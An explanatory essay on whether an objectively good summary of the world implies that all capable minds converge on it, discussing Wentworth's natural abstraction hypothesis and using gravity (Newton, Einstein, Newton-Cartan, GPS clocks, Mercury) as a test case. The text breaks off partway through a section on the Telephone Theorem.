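# Objective abstractions and convergence: why a world that can be summarised well need not lead every mind to the same summaries

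## The two claims and why one does not imply the other

An abstraction is a summary of a system that discards most of its detail and keeps what is needed for some range of predictions. Everyday concepts such as "tree" and physical variables such as the temperature of a gas are both abstractions. Since about 2021, AI theorists have debated the claims that the structure of the world makes some abstractions the right ones, and that every capable mind would end up with those. The first claim does not imply the second.

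A turning gear, for example, is made of an enormous number of atoms, all jiggling with heat. An engineer needs hardly any of this detail to predict what the rest of the machine will do, because the gear's angle and speed determine where the next gear's teeth will be a moment later. The motion of any one atom has no detectable effect two gears away, because collisions with its neighbours scramble it almost at once. Only the atoms' average motion, the rotation, affects the next gear.

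Write X for the full microscopic state of the gear, Y for the state of some distant part of the machine, and f(X) for the summary (angle and speed). The summary is a good one with respect to Y if knowing f(X) allows as good a prediction of Y as knowing all of X:

P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X))

The summary f(X) is far smaller than X, and it works for a great many choices of Y. Most ways of discarding information don't produce a summary like this. For example, a list of how far every thousandth atom in the gear has moved from its resting place would also be a summary of the gear, but it would still be huge and wouldn't help with the next gear.

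### Wentworth's hypothesis and its parts

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put forward the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. He split it into three parts:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
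- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive systems learn and use approximately the same summaries. A cognitive system is anything that learns a model of its surroundings and acts or predicts with it, whether a person, an animal or a trained neural network.

Wentworth considered the first two claims empirical. He thought convergence was more mathematical and should ideally be settled by theorems, with experiments to find out which theorems. He also planned different kinds of tests for abstractability and convergence. He would test abstractability by running a detailed simulation of a physical system, with no learner involved, and checking whether only a small amount of information reaches distant parts. He would test convergence by training a learner in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then looking for those abstractions inside the learner. The first test could succeed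 even if the second failed.

Wentworth's slides keep the same order. They first present small summaries as an empirical finding, and as something that must hold fairly often for science to work the way it does. They introduce convergence only afterwards, with the hypothesis. His favourite illustration elsewhere is a sled on a slope. Billions of things could conceivably affect the sled's speed, yet controlling a dozen or so gives the same speed every time. This is decent evidence for abstractability but weak evidence for convergence, because it concerns what a single species found, with one kind of brain and a lot of communication among its members.

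Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, divided the ideas differently. Their universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Their redundant information hypothesis is that functions of redundant information describe these abstractions well. Information is redundant if one can recover it from many separate parts of a system, as one can work out the speed of the whole gear from any small patch of it. They observed that people sometimes conflate the two hypotheses. They treated the claim that our universe allows good summaries as background, and thought some version of it uncontentious.

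The review defines a "natural" abstraction as one that many systems learn, and the redundant information hypothesis is that every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information. Chan, Lang and Jenner explicitly do not claim the reverse. For example, one can read the gear's speed ω and its temperature T off many different patches, so one can also read off aω + bT for any numbers a and b, but these mixtures are not natural abstractions. The hypothesis could therefore be entirely true, and we still could not tell from a quantity's redundancy whether even one mind will ever learn it. The three reviewers also found no theorem that implied universality in any form.

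### The missing premise

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a November 2024 essay, states the gap most plainly. It argues that when cognitive systems share abstractions, the reason is almost entirely that the systems have similar senses, constraints and goals, and hardly at all a fact about the world. It then considers three ways to defend a version of Wentworth's hypothesis. A defender could add these similarities to the hypothesis as conditions, but might then be left with the truism that identical systems have identical abstractions. A defender could instead claim only that some abstractions survive every change of senses and goals, but would then need to give an example. Or a defender could try to measure how much abstractions change when goals change, hoping that small changes in goals cause only small changes in abstractions.

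The last option on the list accepts that an objective set of abstractions exists but does not claim that most systems will converge on it. The author suggests that general relativity may be objectively the correct way to think about gravity even if not every intelligent agent comes to believe it. In the author's reading, much of the technical work on natural abstractions supports only this position. Establishing convergence would also require proving that the objective set is the "most useful" one in some operational sense.

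Let O(a) mean that the structure of the world singles out the abstraction a, and let U(c, a) mean that the cognitive system c uses a. O(a) does not by itself imply U(c, a), so getting from the first claim to the second requires a further argument.

- Objective set: there are abstractions a such that O(a).
- Convergence: there are abstractions a such that, for most c in some wide class, U(c, a).

The first line contains no c. Getting from it to the second requires a premise such as "for most c, if O(a), then U(c, a)", which is a claim about what minds can sense, how much they can hold in memory, and what they want. Facts about gears alone cannot establish this premise. If the gearbox is running in an empty factory, the angle and speed of one gear still carry everything that matters to the next, but nobody uses them. If an insect then comes in to feed on the grease, which it finds by smell,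 it has no reason to track the gear's angle, even though the gear hasn't changed.

(One can ask whose probabilities P stands for in the formula above. That is a real difficulty for anyone who calls the summary objective. But suppose it solved, and the gap between the two lines is as wide as before.)

Defenders of convergence do offer premises about minds. Chan, Lang and Jenner reconstruct the case in two steps. The first is that for any given set of predictions, some abstractions are much better than others. The second is that most cognitive systems need to predict similar things, because fine details seldom affect them predictably. A mouse running from a cat has to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but can ignore the movement of each hair, and the same would hold for an animal with quite different needs. The second step is plausible, at least for animals of roughly that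 size that face similar problems, but it could not be established by studying cats alone. Wentworth's answer to the 2024 essay also relies on a premise about minds, that a capable system would need far too many resources to do without the natural abstractions.

One complication is that minds are part of the world, so the abstractions they use can change its structure. Wentworth accepts that if enough influential agents adopt an arbitrary abstraction, anyone who wants to predict distant events has to take it into account, and it becomes "natural" in his sense. But this only shows that use can make an abstraction objective, so it doesn't support an argument from objectivity to use.

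*An Ontology of Representations*, an essay critical of several hypotheses of this kind, calls Wentworth's a restatement of convergent realism, an older view in the philosophy of science that the essay traces to Hilary Putnam and Richard Boyd. Convergent realists hold that there is a determinate world independent of minds, that scientific theories describe it approximately, and that these descriptions become more accurate as science goes on. The essay does not dispute Wentworth's mathematics, which shows that some summaries can have a well-defined property. It objects to the further claims that the important summaries in the real world have this property and that any capable learner will find them. A person could accept the first of these claims without accepting the second. Philosophers who believe in natural kinds, categories that match real divisions in nature and do not depend on human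 convention, are often in this position, since they can believe that the divisions exist without believing that anyone will notice them.

### Objective or not, convergent or not

If neither property brings the other with it, there should be abstractions of all four sorts. The table gives a candidate for each.

| | Many different minds use it | Few minds use it |
|---|---|---|
| **The structure of the world singles it out** | The counting numbers, as applied to separate objects | The DNA sequence common to the trees of one species |
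| **The structure of the world does not single it out** | "Apple", as an ordinary image classifier learns it | The metre |

A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* gave the counting numbers as an example they thought beyond doubt. It is a very strong example, because someone who has learned that three and two make five doesn't need to learn it separately for apples, sheep and coins. Another commenter gave the example of the metre. Other cultures measured in yards, cubits and stadia, and if history ran again people would probably settle on some other length. But distance itself belongs with the numbers, since trees would still be taller than grass in any rerun of history.

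A tree's DNA sequence is Wentworth's own example, though he gave it for another purpose. If only one tree were left in the universe, most of its sequence would carry no information about anything far away. But there are many similar trees with nearly the same sequence, so anyone who knows it knows something about trees in the next valley. The sequence therefore passes his test. Yet it is too large for a human brain to hold, and woodpeckers and foresters dealt with trees for a very long time without knowing it. Wentworth would add that people can refer to the sequence and reason about its properties without ever writing it out. They can, but that is a weaker ability than using the sequence to make predictions.

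The image classifier is the weakest of the four examples. It comes from *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), which separates the two claims from the other direction, accepting convergence without granting objectivity. The paper draws on convergent evolution, in which sharks and dolphins developed similar shapes from very different ancestors because both had to move fast through water using little energy. Learners that face similar data under similar pressures may likewise arrive at the same abstraction, but their agreement can be real and still fail when the pressures change. Image classifiers mostly agree with people about which ordinary photographs show an apple, yet an alteration that a person barely sees can make the network classify the apple as a toaster with high confidence.

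"Apple" may still be an objective category whose boundaries the network has learned poorly. We can't tell from agreement on ordinary photographs whether it is, so convergence and objectivity need separate evidence.

### How much convergence

The word "convergence", used so far for a single claim, covers several. Chan, Lang and Jenner divided it into parts, which we can use to distinguish at least four versions of the claim that differ in strength.

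The weakest claim is that each agent uses some subset of the same set of abstractions. One agent tracks a gear's angle and speed, another its mass, and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom inside it. This claim could hold even if two agents had no abstractions in common.

Even this requires the stock of abstractions to consist of separate items. If agents could carry any mixture aω + bT, then two agents with slightly different values of a and b would neither share an abstraction nor clearly fail to share one. Wentworth thinks the stock is approximately discrete, so that a mind may have or lack the concept "tree", but no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to it. In his view, an agent's values help determine which items it picks up, but not which items exist. His evidence is that people work out what a word means from a handful of examples,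 which would be impossible if there were very many candidate meanings. This is good evidence about people but much weaker evidence about other kinds of minds, because the speakers have nearly the same brain. None of the theorems in the 2023 review establishes discreteness for any mind, human or otherwise.

A stronger claim is that any general-purpose agent *could* learn any item in the stock. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but will acquire one within minutes of their first snowfall. The claim is about capacity, so a person who spends their whole life on an equatorial island without learning the concept doesn't refute it. Chan, Lang and Jenner caution that larger systems may keep track of more detail than a human brain can handle.

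The claim that agents *do* learn the same items is stronger again, at least as a prediction about what one would find on looking inside them. It does not follow from capacity, as the islander shows. However, the claims are not quite in order of strength, because this one does not imply capacity. A population of agents might all acquire the same ten abstractions and be unable to acquire an eleventh.

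Finally, agents may rely on the same items when they act. A clockmaker knows that a gear has a temperature but may never think of it while setting the clock. Reliance depends on goals in a way that learning need not, so claiming that agents rely on the same items requires assuming more about their minds than claiming only that they have learned the same items.

Wentworth's 2021 wording, "learn and use", is a claim about which abstractions minds rely on, and so is the definition that opens the 2024 essay. When challenged, defenders often argue for a weaker claim instead. If shown an agent that lacks some abstraction, they answer that it uses a different subset, or that it could learn the missing one if it had to. Both answers are fair, but they defend only the weaker claim. *Abstractions are not Natural* kept getting this kind of response, according to its author, who complained in the comments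 that people immediately agreed that many systems fail to converge, but didn't count this against the hypothesis and went on to discuss another part of it.

### One abstraction or several good ones

John Maxwell suggested another way to weaken the hypothesis in a comment on Wentworth's original announcement. He distinguished a *useful* abstraction hypothesis from a *unique* one. He believed the useful version, which says that some summaries work well for prediction, and that there are few enough of them that a capable learner who searches broadly will probably find the ones people use, along with others. He doubted the unique version, which says there is exactly one natural way to summarise any given phenomenon. Languages, cultures and academic fields arrive at different abstractions even though their members have almost identical brains, and rival schools persist within a single science.

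Another participant in that discussion raised a case that fits his doubt. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep their course between two islands by picturing a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge in case of trouble, which cannot be right, because it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty understanding what a bird's-eye chart represented. Someone who holds the useful version can accept that both methods get the boat to its destination, since the sea and the stars allow a limited number of good schemes and each tradition has settled on one of them.

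One reply to Maxwell is meant to keep uniqueness as well. On this account, the complete summary of a system is everything about it that noise does not wipe out on the way to distant places, and there is only one such summary, apart from differences of labelling. Learners acquire different parts of it, depending on which information they ignore or have no sensors for. The navigators and the mapmakers would then each have part of the same summary.

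The reply works, but only by placing the uniqueness in the world instead of in the learners. The single complete summary is a feature of the ocean, and no sailor has all of it. This is the last option in the 2024 essay, an objective abstraction with no guarantee that any two minds will share it. The reply also uses "part" loosely. Any function of the complete summary counts as a part, including odd mixtures of speed and temperature, so two learners can each hold a part of the same whole and still be as baffled by each other as the navigators and the anthropologists were.

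## General relativity and Newtonian mechanics as a test case

Gravity is a good place to look for an abstraction that is objective but not shared, because physicists understand its two main theories in great detail. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests this example and lists four kinds of intelligent agent that would not come to believe general relativity, even if it is objectively correct. The first doesn't care about understanding gravity, the second was born before anyone had developed the necessary mathematics, the third has a brain that struggles with that mathematics, and the fourth has only goals that Newtonian mechanics can model entirely.

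In the theory that Isaac Newton published in 1687, every mass attracts every other with a force F = GMm/r², where M and m are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, has no such force. Matter curves spacetime (space and time treated as one four-dimensional whole), and a falling body follows the straightest possible path through it.

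Each theory comes with a summary of the system it describes. To predict how a round Earth attracts a distant object using Newton's theory, one needs only the Earth's total mass and the position of its centre, out of everything one could record about some 10⁵⁰ atoms. General relativity requires the same mass, plus the Earth's spin, whose effect is too slight to matter for nearly all purposes. The two summaries are therefore almost the same, but the theories differ in what one calculates from them.

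### How much difference relativity makes

The size of the disagreement depends mainly on GM/rc², where c is the speed of light. This number has no units, and the relativistic corrections for gravity are tiny where it is tiny. Fast motion adds other corrections, of about v²/c². According to *Gravitational time dilation, free fall, and matter waves* (2020), GM/rc² differs by 5.284 parts in ten billion between the ground and the height of a navigation satellite. This implies a value of about 7 parts in ten billion at the Earth's surface.

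For a bridge that weighs ten thousand tonnes, a correction of that proportion is about seven grams. The designer doesn't even need all of Newton's theory of gravity, because a constant downward acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared is enough. Gravity at the top of a hundred-metre tower is weaker than at the foot by about 3 parts in 100,000. That difference is some 45,000 times the relativistic correction, and the designer ignores it too.

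Someone who plans a flight to Mars does need the inverse-square law. The Sun's GM/rc² at the Earth's distance is about one part in a hundred million, so over a path of 500 million kilometres the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity should differ by roughly five kilometres. Sunlight pressing on the spacecraft will push it further off course than that, and the planner has to allow for mid-course corrections anyway. Newton's theory is therefore good enough for choosing the route. When tracking the spacecraft requires more precision, engineers usually use post-Newtonian theory, which *The Riddle of Gravitation* (2011) describes as Newton's theory with first-order relativistic corrections added.

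Navigation engineers have the strictest requirements. A GPS receiver finds its position by comparing the times at which signals left several satellites, and light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. Neil Ashby, a physicist who advised on the system's clocks, explained in Physics Today (*Relativity and the Global Positioning System*, 2002) that position errors exceed a metre unless the satellite clocks agree to within about 4 nanoseconds. Compared with a clock on the ground, a satellite clock loses about 7 microseconds a day because it is moving and gains about 45 because gravity is weaker at its height. The net gain is 38 microseconds a day, nearly ten thousand times the tolerance. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time, which Ashby gave as the navigational error that would build up in a day.

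That figure needs a qualification, which one can find in GPS World's *Inside the box*. A receiver's own clock is cheap and drifts badly, so the receiver treats the correct time t as a fourth unknown alongside the three coordinates of its position **r**. It solves four equations, one for each satellite i:

|**r** − **r**ᵢ| = c(t − tᵢ)

If every satellite clock ran fast by the same amount, all four values of tᵢ would rise together, t would rise with them, and **r** would stay the same. The 11 kilometres is the error in the apparent distance to each satellite, and with identical circular orbits it wouldn't affect the position. This casts doubt on the popular claim, repeated on an astronomy page at Ohio State University, that position fixes would go wrong within two minutes. However, anyone who uses GPS to tell the time would still accumulate the full error of 38 microseconds a day. Real orbits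 are also slightly elliptical, so the clocks speed up and slow down at different times. For an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.02, a typical small departure from a circle, GPS World puts the effect at up to 45 nanoseconds either way, or about 15 metres of distance.

So the navigation engineer needs a correction from relativity, but may not need the theory. Before the first GPS satellite was launched in 1977, people were still unsure how large the clock offset would be, and even whether it would be positive or negative. The builders gave the satellite an adjustable frequency control that covered every possibility, ran its clock in orbit for three weeks and measured the shift. They found 4.425 parts in ten billion, within one per cent of the relativistic prediction. An engineer who knew nothing about relativity could have used that measurement to build the rest of the fleet. Ashby calculated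 that the effects of motion and gravity cancel at a height of about 3,000 kilometres, so if all the satellites had orbited there, the engineer might have found nothing to correct.

Even engineers who know general relativity mostly use it to correct Newtonian calculations. *The Relativistic framework of Positioning systems* (2007) contrasts a fully relativistic design with the usual one, which adds relativistic effects to a Newtonian framework. According to *A Space-Based Autonomous Timekeeping Method Based on Onboard Atomic Clocks*, the standard correction works well for clocks stable to one part in 10¹⁵, but more stable clocks also need corrections for the Earth's flattened shape and the tidal pull of the Sun and Moon.

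### Four ways to miss general relativity

Newton's mechanics serves the bridge builder's goals. She may well have learned about curved spacetime at school and believe in it, yet never use it at work. Convincing every engineer of general relativity would not change how they build bridges. The original example is about *believing* general relativity, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis is about *using* abstractions, and the bridge builder shows that an agent can believe a theory without using it.

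An agent that doesn't care about gravity might lack Newton's theory as well as general relativity. People threw spears accurately for tens of thousands of years without an inverse-square law. But an agent with no interest in gravity may still depend on someone accounting for it. A bank that wants its computers on different continents to agree about the time may rely on satellite clocks, and somebody then has to correct for the 38 microseconds a day that those clocks gain from relativistic effects.

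Einstein himself is a good historical example of the agent born too early. In 1907 he used special relativity and one further idea, that a person in a falling box feels no gravity, to work out that clocks lower down in a gravitational field should run slow. That is already most of what a navigation engineer needs. He could not get from there to a full theory because he lacked a way to describe a geometry that varies from point to point. Bernhard Riemann had supplied the foundation in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had since turned it into a working calculus. Einstein learned that it applied to his problem only in 1912, from his friend the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, and even then he took three more years to complete the theory. The calculus's central object is the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point of spacetime from which one can calculate the interval between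 that point and its neighbours. Einstein needed the metric to take the place of Newton's gravitational field, and he needed the calculus to write equations for it that keep the same form in any system of coordinates.

John Stachel (2006) argued in *The Story of Newstein* that a related mathematical concept, the rule for carrying a direction from one point to another across a curved space without turning it, could have come sooner. All its prerequisites existed by the last third of the nineteenth century, he argued, and only historical accident delayed it to the second decade of the twentieth. If he is right, whether an idea is "too early" depends partly on what other people happen to have worked on.

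A mind that struggles with the mathematics might be unable to learn it, or might learn it but find that using it takes too much computation. The second problem affects everybody. Newton's equations for two bodies have an exact solution, which for a planet is an ellipse. Einstein's theory has ten linked equations in which the gravitational field also acts on itself, and no one has an exact general solution for two orbiting bodies. Physicists first simulated two black holes through their final orbit and merger in 2005, ninety years after Einstein completed the theory.

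In his replies to *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth contrasted correct but inefficient reasoning at a lower level with reasoning that is both efficient and correct, which he said goes through the natural abstractions. For bridges and most spaceflight, Newtonian mechanics is the efficient and correct method. By this standard, general relativity looks more like the inefficient lower level than like the abstraction on which agents should converge, which is awkward for Wentworth's account of naturalness.

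### Mercury and the missing planet

Each of the four agents lacks an interest, a piece of mathematics, mental capacity or a demanding enough goal. The astronomers of the later nineteenth century cared a great deal about gravity and had data that Newton's theory couldn't fit, but they also failed to find general relativity. For more than fifty years, many of them looked for an undiscovered planet that would explain the data.

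Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun moves forward. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this turning per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found a further 38 arcseconds that had no explanation, and Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to 43. Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit were pulling on it. This was sensible, because in 1846 he had used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin had found Neptune within a degree of that position. The proposed planet was named Vulcan, and several observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm a sighting.

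Others altered the law of gravity. In 1894 Asaph Hall pointed out that Mercury would move as observed if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Newcomb provisionally used this exponent in his planetary tables, though calculations of the Moon's orbit later counted against it. Like the measured offset of the first GPS clock, Hall's exponent corrected the predictions in one case but was not derived from a theory.

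Einstein's explanation of November 1915 had no adjustable number. In general relativity, the orbit turns on each circuit by an angle, in radians, of

6πGM / c²a(1 − e²)

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the ellipse (57.9 million kilometres for Mercury) and e is the eccentricity (0.206). This comes to about five ten-millionths of a radian. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and the total is 43 arcseconds.

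The episode counts against any simple version of convergence in which good data and a strong interest lead directly to the objective abstraction. Positing an unseen planet to explain an orbital discrepancy had succeeded with Neptune and failed with Vulcan, and astronomers had no way of knowing in advance which case they were in. Defenders can rightly answer that the discrepancy was eventually explained correctly, and that fifty-six years is a short time for a claim about what capable minds eventually do. But one scientific community found that explanation and then taught it to everyone else, rather than several finding it independently.

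### Newton's theory as a limit

The example treats general relativity as the objective abstraction and Newton's theory as what an agent has if it falls short. This is a weakness because Newton's theory follows from Einstein's when gravitational fields are weak, bodies move slowly compared with light, and pressures and densities are small. The physicist Jürgen Ehlers made the relation exact with frame theory, a single set of equations with a parameter λ that can be thought of as 1/c². Oliynyk and Schmidt (2009) explain in *Existence of families of spacetimes with a Newtonian limit* that these equations are equivalent to general relativity whenever λ is greater than zero and become Newtonian gravity when λ equals zero.

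A clock shows how this works. In a weak field, the ratio of the time τ on a slowly moving clock to the time t on a clock at rest far away is

dτ/dt ≈ 1 − GM/rc² − v²/2c²

If c goes to infinity, both corrections vanish and all clocks agree, as Newton assumed. The first correction, which is navigation engineers' most famous use of general relativity, is just Newton's gravitational potential, GM/r, divided by c².

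Whether Newton's theory is "close enough" still depends on what one wants to know. Fletcher (2019), in *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, holds that a good account of the relation between the two theories should explain why the older one is as successful as it is. His own account contains several Newtonian limits, each tied to a choice of observable quantities. A model can be very close to a Newtonian one in its planets' paths but differ noticeably in its clock readings. Likewise, in the gear example, a summary f(X) is good only with respect to some Y.

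If Newton's theory is the right one for a large, well-defined range of Y, then it has a strong claim to be an objective abstraction too. The bridge builder and the cosmologist would be working at different layers of a single structure, with a known way to derive one layer from the other. The builder's constant 9.8 would be a third layer, the limit of Newton's theory for heights much smaller than the Earth's radius. This fits the weakest version of convergence well, since each agent uses some subset of a shared set of abstractions. It also weakens the gravity case as evidence that intelligent agents could divide the world up in incompatible ways.

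Newton's theory can be objectively correct at some scales even though it is, strictly speaking, false. Most physicists expect general relativity to fail too, at the centres of black holes and wherever quantum effects on gravity become large. If being the limit of a better theory disqualified a theory, physics would probably have no objective abstractions at all. The layered reading is better, and it preserves a weaker form of the original point. General relativity can be objective without being universal, and an agent that lacks it may still hold a different objective abstraction.

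### Force or curvature

A more serious objection to the picture of layers is that the two theories describe gravity with rival concepts that happen to give similar predictions. Newton's theory describes gravity as a force acting across flat space, while Einstein's describes it as curvature, with no force. One number can approach another as c grows, but it is hard to see how curvature could gradually turn into a force.

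Newton-Cartan theory, which Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed in the 1920s, removes much of this objection. It restates Newtonian gravity itself as curvature. In the ordinary version, a falling body obeys

d²**x**/dt² = −∇φ

where **x** is its position and ∇φ is the slope of the gravitational potential φ. The body's mass does not appear, because a heavier body feels a stronger pull but is harder to accelerate by exactly the same factor. Every body at a given place therefore falls in the same way, and one can treat the slope as a property of the place. Moving it to the left gives

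d²**x**/dt² + ∇φ = 0

which has the form of the equation for a straightest path in a curved geometry, with ∇φ as the term that describes how the geometry bends. (One can't do this for electric forces, because two bodies at the same place can carry different charges.) In the ordinary version the density of matter ρ fixes the potential, through ∇²φ = 4πρ in units where G is 1. In Cartan's version it fixes the curvature directly:

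R_ab = 4πρ t_a t_b

Here R_ab measures curvature, and the factors t_a and t_b pick out the direction of time. Space at any moment is flat, as in Euclidean geometry, and only spacetime as a whole is curved. On the force account, the Earth pulls a thrown ball away from straight-line motion. On Cartan's account, the ball travels as straight as it can throughout its flight, and the thrower departs from a straight path because the ground keeps pushing them upwards.

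The philosopher James Weatherall (2014), in *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?*, asked whether the force theory and Cartan's are two theories or one. They allow exactly the same trajectories for a given distribution of matter. Each force description translates into a single curved geometry, but that geometry translates back into more than one force description, because one can add to φ a uniform pull on everything in the universe, adjust the standard of unaccelerated motion to match, and get the same geometry. Weatherall showed that whether the theories are equivalent depends on how one regards these alternative descriptions. If they describe physically different situations, the theories are not equivalent, because the force theory contains distinctions that Cartan's lacks. If they describe the same situation, one can translate either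 theory into the other and back with no loss of content. He leaned towards the second reading, partly because the first leads to contradictions in a universe that matter fills evenly, but he didn't commit to it.

If the second reading is correct, the difference between Newton and Einstein is not "force" versus "curvature". David Malament makes a similar point in *Classical General Relativity*, where he notes that Newton's theory can be restated so that spacetime is curved and its geometry is dynamical rather than fixed. *Exactly Soluble Sector of Quantum Gravity* goes further and argues that the true limit of general relativity is, in general, Cartan's version of Newton's theory rather than the version on flat spacetime.

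The two theories differ in their treatment of time. In Newton-Cartan theory, as in Newton's own, any two clocks that part and meet again agree, whatever routes they took, so it predicts zero instead of the 38 microseconds. It also leaves Mercury's 43 arcseconds unexplained, because it predicts the same orbits as Newton's theory. Weatherall and Manchak showed in *The Geometry of Conventionality* (2014) that in Newtonian gravitation one can always make up for a different choice of geometry by adding a force field of the ordinary kind, but that this is not so in relativity.

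This preserves the layers but makes convergence harder to define. Two communities of physicists could make the same predictions even if one learned gravity as a force and the other as curvature. If Weatherall's second reading is right, they have the same theory, and a translator could prove it to them. Yet someone looking for a concept of gravitational force in their minds would find it only in the first community. There is also a third candidate. Eleanor March, another philosopher of physics, reports that Simon Saunders and Neil Dewar have disputed the common view that Newtonian gravity leads naturally to Cartan's version. Weatherall describes a still sparser geometry of the kind at issue, which has a standard of rotation but no absolute standard of straight, unaccelerated motion. All three candidates predict the same observable orbits.

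The choice can matter to a physicist looking for a better theory. Richard Feynman remarked in the 1960s that theories with identical consequences may suggest very different next steps. General relativity is a fairly short step from Cartan's version of Newtonian mechanics, but Einstein, who started from the force version, took eight years to reach it.

### What survives when theories change

John Worrall, a philosopher of science, developed a general position on such cases in *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989). He took seriously the argument that it would be a miracle if our best theories predicted so much so accurately without being at least roughly true, but also the objection that earlier theories predicted a great deal too, and scientists have since abandoned the things those theories described. He concluded that structure, meaning the relations that the equations express,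 survives changes of theory, while beliefs about the nature of the things related often do not.

Worrall's main example was light. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through, assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic medium, the ether. The ether does not exist, but the same equations follow from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in which light is a changing electromagnetic field. Fresnel had described the pattern correctly despite being wrong about what was vibrating. Worrall acknowledged that this case is unusual, since old equations more often survive only as limiting cases of new ones, as Newton's do.

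Applied to gravity, the view favours the layers. The inverse-square pattern survives in the limit, while the idea of a pull across empty space does not. An older essay, *To What Physics Corresponds*, by Saunders (1993), offers a more surprising survivor. Greek astronomers described the planets as moving on circles whose centres moved on other circles, and schoolbooks present these epicycles as the classic example of a discarded idea. But adding up circular motions is a primitive form of Fourier analysis, the standard modern method for breaking a complicated motion into regular cycles. (A learner that only has to forecast the planets could do well with such sums and no law of gravity, which matters for the neural networks trained on planetary orbits.)

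One limit on what structural realism can do for convergence comes from an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928 against a similar view of Bertrand Russell's. If all we know is that *some* relations with a certain pattern hold among the things in the world, we know almost nothing, because any collection with enough members has relations with that pattern. To say something substantial, a structural realist must add that the relations are real or important ones, and then explain which relations those are.

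The second is that physicists try to recover the results of old theories when they build new ones, and continuity produced this way doesn't tell us what a separate line of enquiry would have found. Einstein, for example, rejected candidate equations because he believed, wrongly in one case, that they would not reduce to Newton's. Saunders took over from Heinz Post the thesis that new theories preserve the well-confirmed patterns of old ones, and he described it as both a historical claim and a methodological one. He also confined it to the mathematical theories of motion and thought it unlikely to hold in any other science, so one should be slow to extend it to concepts like "tree".

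### Whether physics had to arrive here

In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), Ian Hacking asked whether, if a scientific result is correct, any other successful investigation of the same subject would have reached it, at least by implication. Inevitabilists say yes, and contingentists disagree. The physicist Sheldon Glashow had taken a strong inevitabilist position, declaring his faith that intelligent aliens anywhere would arrive at our logical system for explaining protons and supernovae. Andrew Pickering argued for contingency in *Constructing Quarks* (1984), claiming that high-energy physics could have developed without quarks and been just as successful by its own standards.

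Hacking's own position lay between these. He thought that the questions people ask depend on their history, instruments and interests, but that once a question is clear enough to have an answer, the answer may not be up to them. The four agents fit this quite closely. The bridge builder never asks how much faster a clock runs in orbit, but if she did, she would get the same answer as everyone else, 38 microseconds a day.

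Feynman gave inevitabilists some support in his 1962–63 lectures on gravitation. He imagined scientists on Venus who know all about quantum fields but have never noticed gravity, and who then discover that large neutral masses attract each other. Using their usual methods, they look for a new particle to carry the attraction, find that it must have no mass and a particular spin, and require the theory to be consistent. They arrive at Einstein's equations without starting from the idea of curved spacetime. This is a very different route to the same structure, but the scientists are imaginary and Feynman already knew the result.

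The best-known case for contingency comes from quantum mechanics. In the version that became standard after 1927, associated with Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, a particle has no definite position until somebody measures it. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory in which particles have definite positions at all times. Each is guided by the wave function ψ of ordinary quantum mechanics, with velocity

**v** = (ħ/m) Im(∇ψ/ψ)

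where m is the particle's mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and Im takes the imaginary part of a complex number. If the particles start out with the usual statistical distribution, the theory yields the same predictions as the standard version for everything that moves slowly compared with light. James Cushing, in *Quantum Mechanics: Historical Contingency and the Copenhagen Hegemony* (1994), argued that physicists could easily have adopted a theory of this type first. Louis de Broglie had presented one in 1927, and met with little support. Had it caught on, Cushing thought, later physicists might have regarded the Copenhagen version as the eccentric newcomer.

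Contingentists usually have trouble producing an actual alternative, but Cushing had one that works. Still, both versions of quantum mechanics contain the same wave function and the same equation for how it changes, so an inevitabilist of Worrall's kind can say that any physics would have found the shared part and that the rest is interpretation. But whether the world is made of particles with definite paths is an important question, and if successful enquirers need not agree on it, convergence covers less than Glashow had in mind.

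The order of discovery may have mattered too. In Bohm's theory, what happens to one particle can instantly affect another at any distance, and the usual way of writing the theory requires a single universal "now", which physicists had given up when they accepted relativity. By 1927, when de Broglie presented an early version of the theory, they had been used to relativity for two decades. If they had discovered quantum mechanics first, they would have had one less reason to reject his proposal.

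## What would make a set of abstractions objective

Deciding whether force or curvature is the objective way to describe gravity requires a test that doesn't depend on which ideas physicists had first. Wentworth has proposed several such tests, all stated in terms of probability. They are all based on the idea that a good summary of one part of the world consists of the information about it that one could also find elsewhere.

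### Information at a distance

In the game of Telephone, each person in a line whispers to the next what they think they heard. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats the physical world as a long game of this kind. Physical influences travel from each place to its neighbours, so a hot toaster affects a thermometer across the kitchen only through the air in between, one layer after another.

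Call the layers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The mutual information I(M₁; Mₙ) is the number of bits by which knowing Mₙ reduces one's uncertainty about M₁. Passing a message on can garble it but can't add information about the original, so

I(M₁; M₂) ≥ I(M₁; M₃) ≥ I(M₁; M₄) ≥ … ≥ 0

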